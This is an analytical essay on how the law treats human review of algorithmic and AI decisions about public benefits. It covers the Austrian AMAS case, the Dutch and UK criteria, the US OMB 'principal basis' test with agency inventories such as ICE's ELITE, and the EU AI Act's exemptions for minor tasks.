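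The Federal Administrative Court found "no indications" that advisers would treat AMAS as decisive despite the guidelines and controls. The authority had cited expert reports that people tend to adopt algorithmic recommendations, but the court considered the AMS's precautions sufficient to prevent this. PPC Land's account of the ruling describes rules, training and controls at length but gives no figure for how often advisers in the pilot corrected a result.

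Better evidence would have been hard to get, because compulsory use of AMAS never began. The ban also covered storing the data, so the AMS deleted everything connected with AMAS in the autumn of 2020, according to VOL.AT. By 2025 the court was judging a tool that had not existed for almost five years. The absence of indications is therefore weak evidence, since nobody had been able to look for them.

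The court's approach can still be defended. The authority had banned AMAS before its full launch based on a prediction about how staff would behave, and a court may reasonably prefer written rules and working controls to a prediction. If approval required evidence of how staff behave in full use, no agency could ever start. The Supreme Administrative Court had itself asked, among other things, what procedure the AMS *intended* for using the results.

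However, the GDPR requires an organisation to be able to demonstrate that it processes data lawfully, as the Court of Justice repeated in SCHUFA. The AMS should therefore have had to show that advisers exercised judgment, and a lack of evidence either way should have counted against it. The pilot could have supplied some of that evidence. The advisers' formal power to correct the software's output is a poor substitute, since staff in Polish job centres had the same power and rarely used it.

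The ruling is best read as approval of a design. A court could make that approval more useful by requiring, for example, that the agency measure corrections during the first year and report them to the data protection authority. No such condition was needed here, because the AMS no longer had a tool to measure. Its head, Johannes Kopf, said that the ban had destroyed almost all of a roughly €2.5 million investment and that the AMS would not revive AMAS. He added that today one would probably use AI instead of the regression calculations used then.

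The judgment may also carry limited weight outside Austria. Courts in other EU countries have to follow SCHUFA, but they don't have to accept an Austrian court's view of what counts as substantive involvement. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) records that the court did not allow an ordinary appeal, although the authority could still try an extraordinary one.

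### The Dutch criteria for meaningful intervention

The Dutch authority's paper goes further into working conditions than the Austrian court did. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens published it for consultation in March 2025 as a tool for organisations that design human review, and stresses that it is not a checklist. It groups the criteria under four headings:

- **Human:** whether reviewers can consider all the relevant factors, use their own discretion and have the necessary competence.
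- **Technology and design:** automation bias, aversion to algorithms, the interface, the amount and order of the data, its context, and routine.
- **Process:** the timing of the review, workload, authority and support.
- **Governance:** implementation, training, testing and monitoring.

The first heading comes closest to a firm rule, which is that reviewers must be able to judge whether the algorithm's data are enough or whether they need something more. If they have no room for that judgment, the decision could still count as solely automated even though a person made it. In the paper's example, an algorithm flags a warehouse employee for clocking in late, but a human reviewer might quickly see that the employee had a dentist's appointment that day. Similarly, software can flag an amount as fraud because of a misplaced comma that a person would recognise as a typing error.

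The authority doesn't assume that more human judgment is always better. Reviewers have their own biases, and reducing these may be a good reason to use an algorithm. Asking an applicant for extra information can itself be intrusive. The paper also notes that people find it hard to defend a hunch against a precise number. An interviewer who doubts a candidate's leadership may start to question that judgment once the software gives the candidate a 9.

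By these criteria, AMAS does well on training, authority and monitoring. Its weak points would be workload, given the complaint about short consultations, and the order of the data, since the score was there at the start. An agency can test both, and the paper lists testing and monitoring as part of governance.

Australia's aged care tool would do much worse on meaningful human intervention. The authority suggests that organisations can generally arrange such intervention well for rule-based algorithms, because people can follow how they work. The Australian tool is rule-based, but the delegates who sign its results lack the power they would need for their review of the funding class to be meaningful.

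### The British definition

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with four new articles, 22A to 22D, in the UK's version of the GDPR. These took effect on 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". In judging this, an organisation must consider, among other things, the extent to which it reached the decision through profiling.

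British law now makes explicit how the European guidelines had interpreted the word "solely". The reference to profiling is also in line with SCHUFA, which UK courts may take into account but are not bound by, because it came after Brexit. An official who signs off a predicted risk with little other information will find it harder to claim meaningful involvement than one who uses the prediction alongside an interview and a full file.

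At the same time, the Act relaxed the restrictions on decisions that meet the definition. Under the old rule, an organisation could not make a significant decision by solely automated means unless an exception applied. Now it generally can, if it tells the person about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The stricter approach still applies to decisions that use sensitive data, which need either the person's explicit consent, or a substantial public interest together with a contract or a law that requires or authorises the decision.

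A British agency like Doyle's would remain under the stricter rule, because a home care assessment uses health data. An agency that scored people for employment support without health information could automate the whole decision and offer human intervention afterwards. People who don't complain would lose out, but the agency may also be less tempted to put a worker at the end of the process purely for legal cover, since it would gain less by doing so.

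In AI guidance that predates the Act, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, said that human reviewers should not routinely apply a system's recommendation. They should weigh it against other factors, and they need actual influence on the decision, including the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. This standard is close to the Dutch approach, and a signature alone would not meet it.

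The Act also lets the Secretary of State make regulations specifying when human involvement does or does not count as meaningful, and this power could matter more than any guidance. These regulations could give agencies certainty about common arrangements. They could also make a weak form of review sufficient, in which case evidence about how workers behave would no longer affect how a decision is classified.

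### Has the EU changed Article 22?

As of early December 2026, it has not. The European Commission proposed a change in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. EDRi (2026), the position paper of a network of digital rights groups, objects that the proposal would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. The proposal would also allow an organisation to treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

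The contract provision would matter a good deal to banks and employers, but much less to a benefits agency, which has no contract with its applicants. Changing Article 22 from a prohibition to a permission could affect all of them, because courts might then read its conditions less strictly than the Court of Justice did in SCHUFA, where the Court relied partly on the prohibition.

Member states resisted the changes to Article 22's structure early on, and an initial compromise text in the Council, where national governments negotiate, appeared to drop them, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The two institutions cannot negotiate a final text until the European Parliament settles its own position, which it expects to do in February, according to Rudl's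 *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026).

In a December 2025 newsletter, the Austrian data protection authority predicted that negotiations would take at least two to three years because the package went well beyond technical adjustments (Datenschutzbehörde (2025)). Until they finish, an EU agency that wants to rely on its workers' involvement has to meet the test in SCHUFA. If its tool is an AI system, the agency must also consider the AI Act's separate test of whether the system materially influences the outcome.

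## Output that is "a principal basis" for a decision

In the US federal government, the safeguards around an AI tool depend on whether its output is "a principal basis" for a decision that matters to someone. The phrase comes from two memos by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how federal agencies run. The Biden administration issued the first, M-24-10, in March 2024. The Trump administration replaced it with M-25-21 in April 2025 and kept the phrase.

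The memos bind federal agencies, such as the Social Security Administration, but not the state agencies that assess people for home care under Medicaid. If Marian Doyle had applied to a federal agency, the memos would have covered the language model that condensed 140 pages of hospital records into one, but not the table that turned her score into 10 hours, because both memos exclude software that only follows rules people wrote. The agency would have had to decide whether the one-page summary was a principal basis for her award.

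### From "rights-impacting" to "high-impact"

OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) defined AI as rights-impacting if its output was a principal basis for a decision about a particular person or organisation that had a "legal, material, binding, or similarly significant effect" on their civil rights, equal opportunities or access to critical government services. A separate category, safety-impacting AI, covered dangers to life, health, infrastructure and the environment.

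OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) merged the two categories into high-impact AI. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, found that the range of systems covered stayed largely the same, and they consider the continuity more striking than the changes. (Friedler contributed to the 2024 memo.)

Each memo also lists uses that an agency must presume belong in the higher class. The 2025 list includes deciding who receives or keeps federal benefits, detecting benefit fraud, assessing patients' risks and allocating care under public insurance, so it would cover an application like Doyle's. The 2024 list also included recommendations and risk assessments about protecting children, older people and disabled people. The 2025 list omits that entry, the entries on elections and many of those on education.

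An agency with a high-impact tool must test it before use, write an impact assessment, monitor the results, train the staff who use it, provide suitable human oversight, offer affected people a human review and an appeal where appropriate, and take feedback from users and the public. The impact assessment must include the findings of a reviewer who did not help develop the tool and the signature of an official who accepts the risk. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the tool. Limited pilots are exempt, and an agency's Chief AI Officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk or seriously impede critical operations.

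Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, compared the duties in the two memos and concluded that the newer one leaves more to each agency's discretion. Several of the changes bear directly on decision-support tools:

| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| When the presumption covers a listed use | AI controls or significantly influences the outcome | AI serves as a principal basis for the decision |
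| Who can rebut the presumption | The Chief AI Officer, who may not delegate this | An appropriate agency official |
| What that person must produce | A risk assessment specific to the system and its context | Written documentation for the Chief AI Officer |
| When OMB receives it | Within 30 days | On request |
| Notice to a person after an adverse decision that used AI | Required | Not a minimum duty |
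| Choice of a human alternative | Required where practicable | Not a minimum duty |

The new wording of the presumption is circular. In 2024, an agency had to presume that a benefits tool was rights-impacting if it significantly influenced outcomes, and could then try to show that its output was not a principal basis. Read literally, the 2025 presumption applies only if the output is a principal basis, which is the point in dispute. Agencies generally have not read it this way. They record many tools as presumed high-impact because of their subject matter and then rebut the presumption. But an agency that read it literally could skip both the presumption and the written determination.

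### Footnote 27 and the word "a"

Under M-25-21, a tool can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so a worker's signature does not determine its classification. The memo also recognises risks from AI that "merely informs" a decision, even if the people involved don't know how far it influenced them. But under footnote 27, which appears in a copy of the memo released by the ACLU (2025), AI can be part of a process in a high-impact category without being high-impact itself if its output does not actually serve as a principal basis for the decision.

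These passages are compatible. The first two describe where risk can arise, and the footnote limits which tools need the seven safeguards, so a tool can carry some risk without needing all of them. However, in the sentence the footnote is attached to, OMB tells agencies to evaluate the tool's specific output and its potential risks. An agency that writes "the tool only informs the officer" therefore still has to work out what the output contributes and what happens when it is wrong.

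OMB did not define "a principal basis" in either memo. Just Security argued in early 2025 that the word "a" makes the threshold fairly low, since the output need only be an important factor, not the predominant one. On that reading, a decision can have several principal bases. Doyle's award rested on the nurse's ratings, but the shower rating also depended on what the summary left out, so the agency couldn't dismiss the summary merely by pointing out that the ratings mattered more. If the phrase were "the principal basis", an agency could dismiss almost any tool that way.

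Others think the threshold is high. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told the trade outlet FedScoop that it was "a pretty high definitional bar." The word "principal" excludes minor factors. But the text can be read either way, and the agency that would have to do the extra work chooses the reading.

### The 2025 inventories

Agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI uses. In its inventory for 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) classed two of nearly 450 uses as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’*. The share was 23 percent at the Department of Homeland Security, 36 percent at the Justice Department and 59 percent at Veterans Affairs.

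Part of the difference must come from what the departments do. NASA reported one high-impact use among 425, which is unsurprising for a space agency. HHS's figure is harder to explain, because the definition of high-impact use includes effects on human health and safety, a category Wirtschafter described as "built for them".

Rebuttals explain some of the gap. HHS presumed that another 13 uses were high-impact and then determined that they were not. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* counted 51 high-impact uses at DHS, 46 for which the department had rebutted the presumption, and 108 others. Of the uses that were either high-impact or rebutted, HHS had rebutted 13 of 15 and DHS 46 of 97. But even if HHS had kept all 15, its high-impact share would have been only about 3 percent, so most of the gap depends on which tools HHS presumed to be high-impact in the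 first place.

HHS did not list one AI tool as presumed high-impact in its 2025 inventory, though it had placed this use in a higher-risk category the year before. The tool, which was still not in service, would use generative AI to read essays from applicants for health-service scholarships and "do the first cut at scoring". HHS may have changed the classification because OMB had meanwhile dropped eligibility for student aid from its list. HHS did not answer FedScoop's questions, and the outlet could not tell whether the department had misclassified anything.

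### HHS's tools for children's cases

HHS's Office of Refugee Resettlement cares for migrant children who are in the country without a parent. When the border agency separates a child from a parent, a court settlement requires the agency to send the office certain details about the parent. These details arrive as a block of free text, sometimes with required items missing, and the office used to track them inconsistently, by hand.

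Software from the data company Palantir sorts the text into fields and checks that nothing is missing. According to HHS's *Structuring and Validating Completeness of Case Data Information*, staff make the final review and ask the border agency for anything that appears to be missing. HHS called the tool safety-impacting in 2024. A year later, the department rebutted the presumption of high impact, saying that the tool was "narrowly focused on extracting key data points" and that its output was not a principal basis for a significant decision.

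HHS's argument has considerable merit. Nobody chooses a child's placement based on a check for blank fields, and finding gaps sooner should help the office obtain the parents' details. The tool could do most harm by marking an incomplete record as complete. Staff follow up on what appears to be missing, so nobody might then contact the border agency, and the tool's output would be the main reason. M-25-21 applies to actions as well as decisions, and its account of risk includes AI that "silently declines to take an action". HHS could strengthen its case by publishing how often staff catch such errors in their final review.

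The same office receives hundreds of "notices of concern" a day about the safety of children who have left its care, and it has too few staff to keep up. HHS's 2024 entry, *Triaging Notice of Concern Submissions*, describes an AI tool that would organise the notices and recommend which ones staff should review first. HHS stressed that the AI would not make decisions, but still classed the tool as safety-impacting.

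The 2025 inventory has a very similar entry that covers extracting data and checking completeness but does not mention priorities. HHS again rebutted the presumption. The public inventory does not show whether the software still ranks notices. If HHS has abandoned the ranking, the lower classification is much easier to defend. If it has not, a child in danger could wait behind less urgent cases, as the man with the muscle disease did.

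Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that HHS and DHS appeared to be using the phrase "a principal basis" as a workaround. Anex-Ries questioned whether the agencies were reading the phrase faithfully or opportunistically, and complained that the published justification was only two sentences long. The children's tools don't prove bad faith, since footnote 27 expressly allows this kind of argument. The complaint about length is stronger, because two sentences cannot show what staff do when the software makes a mistake.

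### ICE's address tool

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of DHS, has used Palantir's Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement (ELITE) tool since June 2025. According to DHS's inventory entry, *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, language models extract addresses from criminal records and warrants so that officers don't have to do so by hand. DHS presumed the tool to be high-impact but rebutted the presumption, arguing that the outputs are "limited to normalized address data", that officers validate them before acting, and that enforcement decisions draw on a full investigation.

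404 Media's *‘ELITE’*, based on internal ICE material, reports that the app fills a map with potential deportation targets, opens a dossier on each person and gives a "confidence score" for the person's current address. The score uses data from HHS and other agencies, according to 404 Media's *Here is the User Guide for ELITE*. Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan (2026), in *From Records to Raids*, contrast the department's description with reporting and sworn testimony that ICE also uses the tool to find "target rich" areas. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* describes a federal court case in which the use of ELITE in street arrests came up.

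Both accounts of ELITE could be accurate. M-25-21 covers the functions of a system that use or rely on AI, not necessarily the whole system, so DHS may have classified only the extraction of addresses and treated the map and dossiers as ordinary software. But a map that plots addresses extracted by AI arguably relies on AI too. The outputs are also more than tidied addresses, since elsewhere in the same entry DHS describes them as "enriched leads", which officers sort by whether they are worth acting on.

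Even an address can be a principal basis for an action. If the model extracts an old address from a warrant, officers could go to the home of a family unconnected to the case. The department says officers validate the output, which should catch many such errors if they do so reliably. But the entry does not include how often officers correct an address. ICE officers rarely rejected detention recommendations from the agency's earlier risk assessment tool, so the claim that their review catches errors needs evidence.

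The entry ends with a statement that the AI is not "a primary basis" for enforcement, whereas OMB's phrase is "a principal basis". The words are close in meaning, but "primary" more strongly suggests first in importance, so an address could be one of several principal bases without being a primary one.

Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues note that the public still lacks information on ELITE's accuracy, its precise data sources, how its users are trained and the safeguards around human review. Loftus (2026) reports in *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* that the government never published a legally required privacy assessment. 404 Media reported that immigrant rights lawyers have gone to court for documents including contracts and training material.

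### What DHS changed in July 2026

DHS revised its inventory in July 2026, more than three months after the deadline for high-impact tools to meet the minimum duties. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* compared the new version with the one from January.

The border agency moved a mobile identity tool for travellers out of the high-impact class without giving a reason and erased what it had written about managing the tool's risks. DHS also lowered the class of a visa database that uses facial recognition to detect fraud, on the grounds that officers use it as an advanced search function. ICE returned a licence-plate tool to pilot status, although it had been operational since September 2025, and deleted the entries on safeguards. M-25-21 exempts pilots from the minimum duties only if they are limited in scale and duration and the Chief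 AI Officer has certified them.

Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology said that "the file gets thinner" when DHS decides a system is lower-risk than it first thought. This is because an agency that has rebutted the presumption no longer needs the impact assessment that would let outsiders test the rebuttal.

Some changes went the other way. DHS reclassified a Transportation Security Administration screening tool as high-impact and described its safeguards. ICE disclosed the supplier, risks and safeguards of a real-time translation tool that it classes as high-impact. This appears to be the tool that DHS had earlier kept out of the rights-impacting category, a decision Just Security criticized. ICE had been using it for about a year before it was listed as deployed in the inventory. ICE also retired its "Hurricane Score", a high-impact tool that rated from one to five how likely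 people were to abscond during their immigration cases.

### The hiring memo's test of justification

Kupor gave the fullest official reading of "a principal basis" on 27 August 2026, in the memo on AI in federal hiring. The memo states the views of the Office of Personnel Management, which consulted OMB. If it conflicts with M-25-21, M-25-21 prevails. The memo covers only hiring, and applicants cannot enforce it in court.

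Kupor wants agencies to use more AI, partly to cut the average time to hire to 80 days. OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, called some agencies "overly cautious" for treating any AI in hiring as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). Starr argued that AI that complements human judgment leads to better outcomes.

Kupor nonetheless rejects the idea that a signature is enough. The test of what supplies a decision's justification is "functional, not formal". To keep a tool out of the high-impact class, an agency needs a documented record showing that the official's independent review supplied it. Kupor applies the test to several common uses:

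| Use of AI | Generally not high-impact if | High-impact if |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising a file and checking eligibility | The official reviews the whole package and justifies the result from the source documents | Officials in practice approve the output without reviewing the record |
| Recommending whom to reject or select | The file also records the official's own conclusion and the evidence for it | The official's reasons merely restate the AI's reasons |
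| Scoring or ranking applicants | The official can trace each score to the adopted scoring plan and the applicant's answers, and certifies it on that basis | Nobody can trace the score, or AI alone scores applicants with no reviewable basis for certifying the result |

For summaries and eligibility checks, the output must point to the documents it relies on, and the agency must check samples for accuracy. Kupor asks for particular attention to results that would remove an applicant from consideration.

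An agency that followed these demanding conditions would give applicants more protection than one that only required a click. Anex-Ries considered the guidance generally positive because it gives agencies clear instructions, but objected that a tool can greatly affect an outcome without being classed as high-impact. For instance, a recommendation about a candidate would "pretty logically" affect the hiring decision.

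This objection exposes a difficulty in Kupor's reading, because the memo repeatedly contrasts the official's judgment with the AI's output, as if only one of them could justify the decision. That would suit a test of *the* principal basis, but under a test of *a* principal basis, a worker could rely heavily on a summary and also find independent support in the documents, and both could count. Kupor's reading does give footnote 27 a workable meaning, since an agency needs some way to distinguish a tool that a worker consults from one that the decision rests on. But it sets the threshold closer to "the principal basis" than OMB's wording requires.

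The scoring test has another weakness, because a score can be easy to trace and still determine the result. M-25-21 doesn't cover Doyle's rules-based table, but the table is an example. Each of her 18 points comes from a recorded answer, and an official could confirm the arithmetic in a minute, but the table still fixed her hours unless someone overrode it. Kupor could reply that people adopted the scoring plan, so their judgment justifies the result. That reply is convincing when the plan states exactly how many points each answer earns, but less convincing when an AI system rates how well a person's answers fit a loosely worded criterion, because the system then supplies part of the judgment.

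### Doyle's file under the same test

If a benefits agency adopted Kupor's test, Doyle's summariser would count as high-impact. The worker read one page and did not review the other 140, so she could not have justified the award from the whole record.

An auditor could easily miss this, because the written reasons never mention the summary. Links from the summary to its sources would not reveal the omission either, because they would lead the worker only to documents the software had used, and the physiotherapist's note she needed was not among them.

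She could have found the note by reading the whole file, but at a minute a page, its 140 pages would have taken 2 hours and 20 minutes. If all 40,000 of the agency's annual files were that long, reading them would take about 93,000 hours, or 58 full-time workers at 1,600 hours a year each. If workers instead spent 20 minutes on each file, reading the summary and checking the passages it cites, about eight could do the work. The agency cannot save those 50 posts and also claim the lower class by saying that its workers read the whole record.

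The agency could still have good reasons to use the summariser. A worker who reads everything may find documents faster with it, or notice something she would have missed. The agency could also accept the high-impact designation, keep the larger saving and carry out the seven duties. Kupor reminds agencies that a high-impact designation does not prohibit them from using a tool.

### Can a review be independent after the summary?

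Kupor's test requires a worker to know whether she would have reached the same result from the source documents alone, which she can't easily know once she has read the summary. In the Los Angeles experiment, wrong chatbot suggestions led many caseworkers to give wrong answers to questions they would probably have got right on their own. A worker who can open the full file should do better, but a summary that omits the shower gives her no reason to look for a problem there.

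One remedy is for the worker to read the documents and record a provisional view before opening the summary. Her first view would then be independent of the summary, which could serve as a check on it. The agency would lose most of the time it hoped to save, so it might reserve this procedure for refusals and for awards close to a threshold.

For the remaining files, the agency could test the process by having a second worker assess a sample of, say, 200 complete files without seeing the summaries or the first worker's decisions. The agency would also need to compare pairs of workers who both worked without summaries, because people sometimes disagree even when no software is involved. Even if the second worker reached the same result in all 200 files, the true rate of different results could be as high as about 1.5 percent, or 600 of 40,000 applicants.

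Computer logs can add to this evidence but not replace it. A log can show that a worker opened a 140-page file for three minutes, which makes a full review implausible. If the file stayed open for two hours, she may have read it or left it open while doing something else.

Investigators would also need the summary as it appeared to the worker. Kupor requires agencies to keep each hiring action documented and auditable, but there is no general guarantee that AI material will survive. *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (Graham, 2026) reports that the National Archives gave agencies this advice in August 2026. A benefits agency that wants to be able to prove independent review later should therefore decide in advance to keep the summary, the software version and the worker's provisional view.

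### Who checks the classification?

Under M-25-21, an agency official documents the reasons for rebutting the presumption that a tool is high-impact and notifies the agency's Chief AI Officer, who can revisit the decision at any time. OMB can ask to see the decision, and the agency must publish a summary where law and policy allow. A reviewer who did not help develop the tool is required only for the impact assessment, which an agency need not write for a tool that is not high-impact. The decision to remove the safeguards can therefore escape independent review.

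Kupor's model form for agencies has a box for "not high-impact" and a space for a concise explanation. It also commits the agency to reconsider if tests or audits show that the human review is not working. This is useful, but depends on somebody carrying out the tests. Langevin warns that agencies differ widely in staff and expertise, and cites a 2023 study that found nearly half of federal agencies had failed to publish required AI inventories.

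An inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog, can provide a more independent check. In September 2026, the Small Business Administration's inspector general examined a pilot model that could flag pandemic relief loans as fraudulent. Managers said the use was not high-impact, but the inspector general disagreed, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). OMB's list supports the inspector general, since it includes detecting attempts to use government services fraudulently. The owner of a flagged business may face an investigation because of the model, even if, as the managers could argue, the flag does nothing more than prompt it.

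The inspector general found that the pilot was missing from the agency's public inventory, so anyone relying on the inventory could not have challenged the pilot's classification. The agency also had no process for identifying high-impact uses. It accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to create such a process, but none required it to reclassify the pilot.

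## Systems that do not "materially influence" the outcome

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, imposes heavy requirements on "high-risk" AI systems. A system that helps decide who gets public benefits or care normally counts as high-risk, even if a person makes the final decision. But its provider, the company or public body that develops and supplies it, can exempt it by showing that it performs one of four kinds of minor task. The theory is that software limited to such tasks does not materially influence the outcome.

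The European Commission published the most detailed official reading of these rules, its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, on 19 May 2026. The guidelines will not be binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, expects national authorities to start from them, so a provider that departs from them will need to document good reasons.

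### The listed uses

Annex III of the Act lists specific uses of AI in eight areas, including education, employment, policing and migration. Point 5(a) covers AI that public authorities, or others acting on their behalf, use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential public benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The European Commission counts long-term care, unemployment and invalidity benefits, social housing and employment services as essential. Eligibility includes how much a person receives. If Marian Doyle's agency were in the EU, a tool that suggested 10 hours of care instead of 16 would therefore be on the list, even though nobody disputes that she qualifies.

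The tool must also be AI, which the Act defines as a system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The table that turned Doyle's score into hours probably falls outside this definition, because people wrote every rule in it. The boundary is unclear, though, because a list of AI types that the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added to the Act includes "expert and knowledge-based systems". Still, the software that most directly set her hours could fall outside the AI Act, as it would fall outside the US memos. If the agency replaced the table with a machine-learning model that allocated its limited home care hours, the model would be high-risk, and the Commission gives almost exactly that example.

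A use stays on the list of high-risk uses even if a worker signs off on the decision. The European Commission reasons that human involvement cannot change what a system is for. High-risk systems are already required to have human oversight, so a provider cannot take a system out of that class merely by adding it. The worker's role matters only as evidence that the tool's own task is minor.

### Four kinds of minor task

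To be exempt under Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act, a system needs to meet only one of four conditions. According to the Act's preamble, a system without material influence does not affect the substance, and therefore the outcome, of a decision. The European Commission interprets the conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights.

The first condition covers narrow procedural tasks, which change the form or arrangement of information without judging it. Examples are sorting documents into fixed categories, finding duplicates and turning free text into data fields. The software that checked Doyle's form for gaps would qualify. The condition excludes tools that score documents or label some as less useful, because scoring or labelling involves a judgement that could affect the whole assessment.

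Software may also improve the result of work that a person has already finished. A tool meets this condition if it tidies the grammar in the completed report by Doyle's nurse and links each rating to the note that supports it. A tool that changed the rating for walking from 3 to 6 would not, because an improvement must leave the applicant's rights and financial position unchanged. Tools that flag contradictions are harder to classify. The Commission accepts them as quality control, but a flag could lead the nurse to correct the zero for bathing, which would give Doyle six more hours. The nurse would supply the reasons for the change, but she would not have made it without the tool.

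An agency can also use AI to look for patterns in past decisions, or for decisions that depart from them. It might search a year of completed eligibility checks and find that one office refuses far more stroke patients than the others. The software may compare decisions only after officials have finished their assessments, and it may not propose a result for a live case. If a comparison leads an official to reconsider a decision, the official must review all the evidence again, including what the first assessor considered.

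The last condition covers preparatory tasks, such as indexing, searching and linking files before the assessment begins. In the Commission's example from public benefits, a tool gives an official the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines, which are general information that the official can apply to any similar case. In the Commission's view, a tool that recommends a result for a particular applicant plays a decisive role and so cannot be preparatory. The Commission looks at the task's role and how close it comes to the final decision, which is largely the positional sense of "tangential". Under the preamble, the task's possible impact on the later assessment must also be very low.

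The four conditions do not require a provider to measure its system's influence. The Commission rules out any separate assessment of risk beyond them, so a company could not leave the high-risk class by showing, even in an excellent trial, that workers ignore its system's recommendations. Evidence that workers follow the recommendations could still count against an exemption, because the Commission wants authorities to read each condition in light of the requirement that the system does not materially influence the outcome.

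### Why profiling cancels the exemption

A system on the list that profiles people is always high-risk, however small its task. The European Commission applies the GDPR's definition of profiling, which covers only processing meant to evaluate something about a person.

The rule makes sense because a profile adds a new judgement about the applicant, whereas a clerical tool only rearranges what is already in the file. Sorting applicants by age is not necessarily profiling, but using their age and diagnoses to predict who will soon need a nursing home is. Assuming Austria's AMAS counted as AI, it would have been high-risk under this rule, no matter how freely advisers could correct it.

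A system can also lose the exemption by profiling the officials whose decisions it reviews. The Commission describes a recruitment tool that looks for unusual decisions and, in doing so, evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. Without that profiling, the tool could have been exempt as a detector of patterns. A benefits agency that used such a detector to rate its caseworkers would also risk losing the exemption.

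A summariser could end up profiling people. It evaluates nothing when it copies "fell twice in March" from a hospital letter, but if it adds that Doyle has a high risk of further falls, and no clinician wrote that, it has made a prediction about her health. The provider could reply that the definition depends on the system's purpose and that a stray sentence is an error. That reply would be hard to defend if such sentences appeared regularly, or if the sales material promised "risk insights".

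### Benefit tools on both sides of the line

The European Commission works through a number of tools for benefits and care:

| Tool | Class in the draft | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends whether a person should get unemployment benefit, and how much | High-risk | It evaluates eligibility |
| Flags sickness-benefit claims for a human fraud check | High-risk | A flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal |
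| Answers a case handler's legal questions about a particular applicant | High-risk | The answers influence the decision |
| Looks up facts for a case handler, such as an applicant's age | Exempt | It supplies existing facts, which the handler must review |
| Summarises medical reports for a decision on healthcare benefits | Exempt | It only summarises, and the handler must review the reports |
| Translates applications | Exempt | The step is unavoidable but not decisive |
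| Chooses which office or official should assess an application | Not a listed use | It does not evaluate eligibility |

In the Commission's fraud example, the tool is high-risk because it determines who is investigated, even though a person investigates every flagged claim and makes the decision. The Commission also considers software that ranks applications for income support high-risk, because the ranking influences when people get help. The sorter that left a man with a muscle disease waiting nine weeks would probably be high-risk too, although it never affected the worker's decision.

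The example closest to Doyle's case is a tool that summarizes medical reports. The Commission exempts such a tool only if the case handler reviews the relevant information in the reports before deciding. Doyle's worker relied on the summary alone, so her agency's practice would not meet this condition.

The example also fits poorly with the Commission's principles. Under them, a tool for visa files can sort documents into folders only if it doesn't filter out or hide any of them. A summariser that cuts 140 pages to one hides a great deal, even though it never labels what it leaves out as less useful. A defender could answer that nothing is hidden, because the worker still has to review the reports. That is convincing if "relevant information" means everything in the full record that bears on the decision, but if it means only the passages the summary points to, the worker will never reach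 the physiotherapist's note about the shower.

The Commission also exempts software that transcribes and summarises a conversation between a case handler and an applicant, provided that the handler was present and can check the summary. This exemption is easier to justify, because someone who was in the room may remember that the applicant mentioned the shower, whereas a worker who reads a summary of other people's records has nothing to compare it with. But the exemption does not require the handler to check the summary, and a handler with five interviews in a day may not remember much of the first.

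### Tools that work together

A company might try to avoid the high-risk class by dividing its product into modules and claiming an exemption for each. The European Commission would treat AI systems as a single system if their joint outputs materially influence an individual decision. If Doyle's summary fed a model that suggested her hours, the summariser and the model would both be high-risk, even if the summariser could be exempt on its own. The same applies to AI agents that pass work to one another. A module can keep its exemption if it is separable and does not contribute to outputs that materially influence the examination of an individual case.

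The classification is less clear when an AI summary affects the ratings that go into an ordinary points table, as it did for Doyle. A regulator could argue that the summary influenced the examination of her case. The provider could answer that the summariser sends no data to the table and that the table is not AI, so there is no combined AI system to classify.

### The provider classifies its own product

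A provider that relies on the exemption must write down its assessment before it puts the system on the market or into service. The European Commission expects the assessment to cover the system's intended purpose, why the use is on the list, which condition applies and why, and why the system does not profile anyone. The provider must also register the system in an EU database. National market surveillance authorities can ask for the assessment, evaluate the classification and order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules. They can also penalise a provider that misclassified a system to avoid those rules.

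In July 2026 the European Union kept the duty to register but removed two entries from the form: a short summary of the provider's grounds for the exemption, and the countries where the system is available. The public will therefore be able to see which of the four conditions a provider relies on, but not its reasons. The US inventories gave more explanation, though critics complained that agencies published only two sentences of justification.

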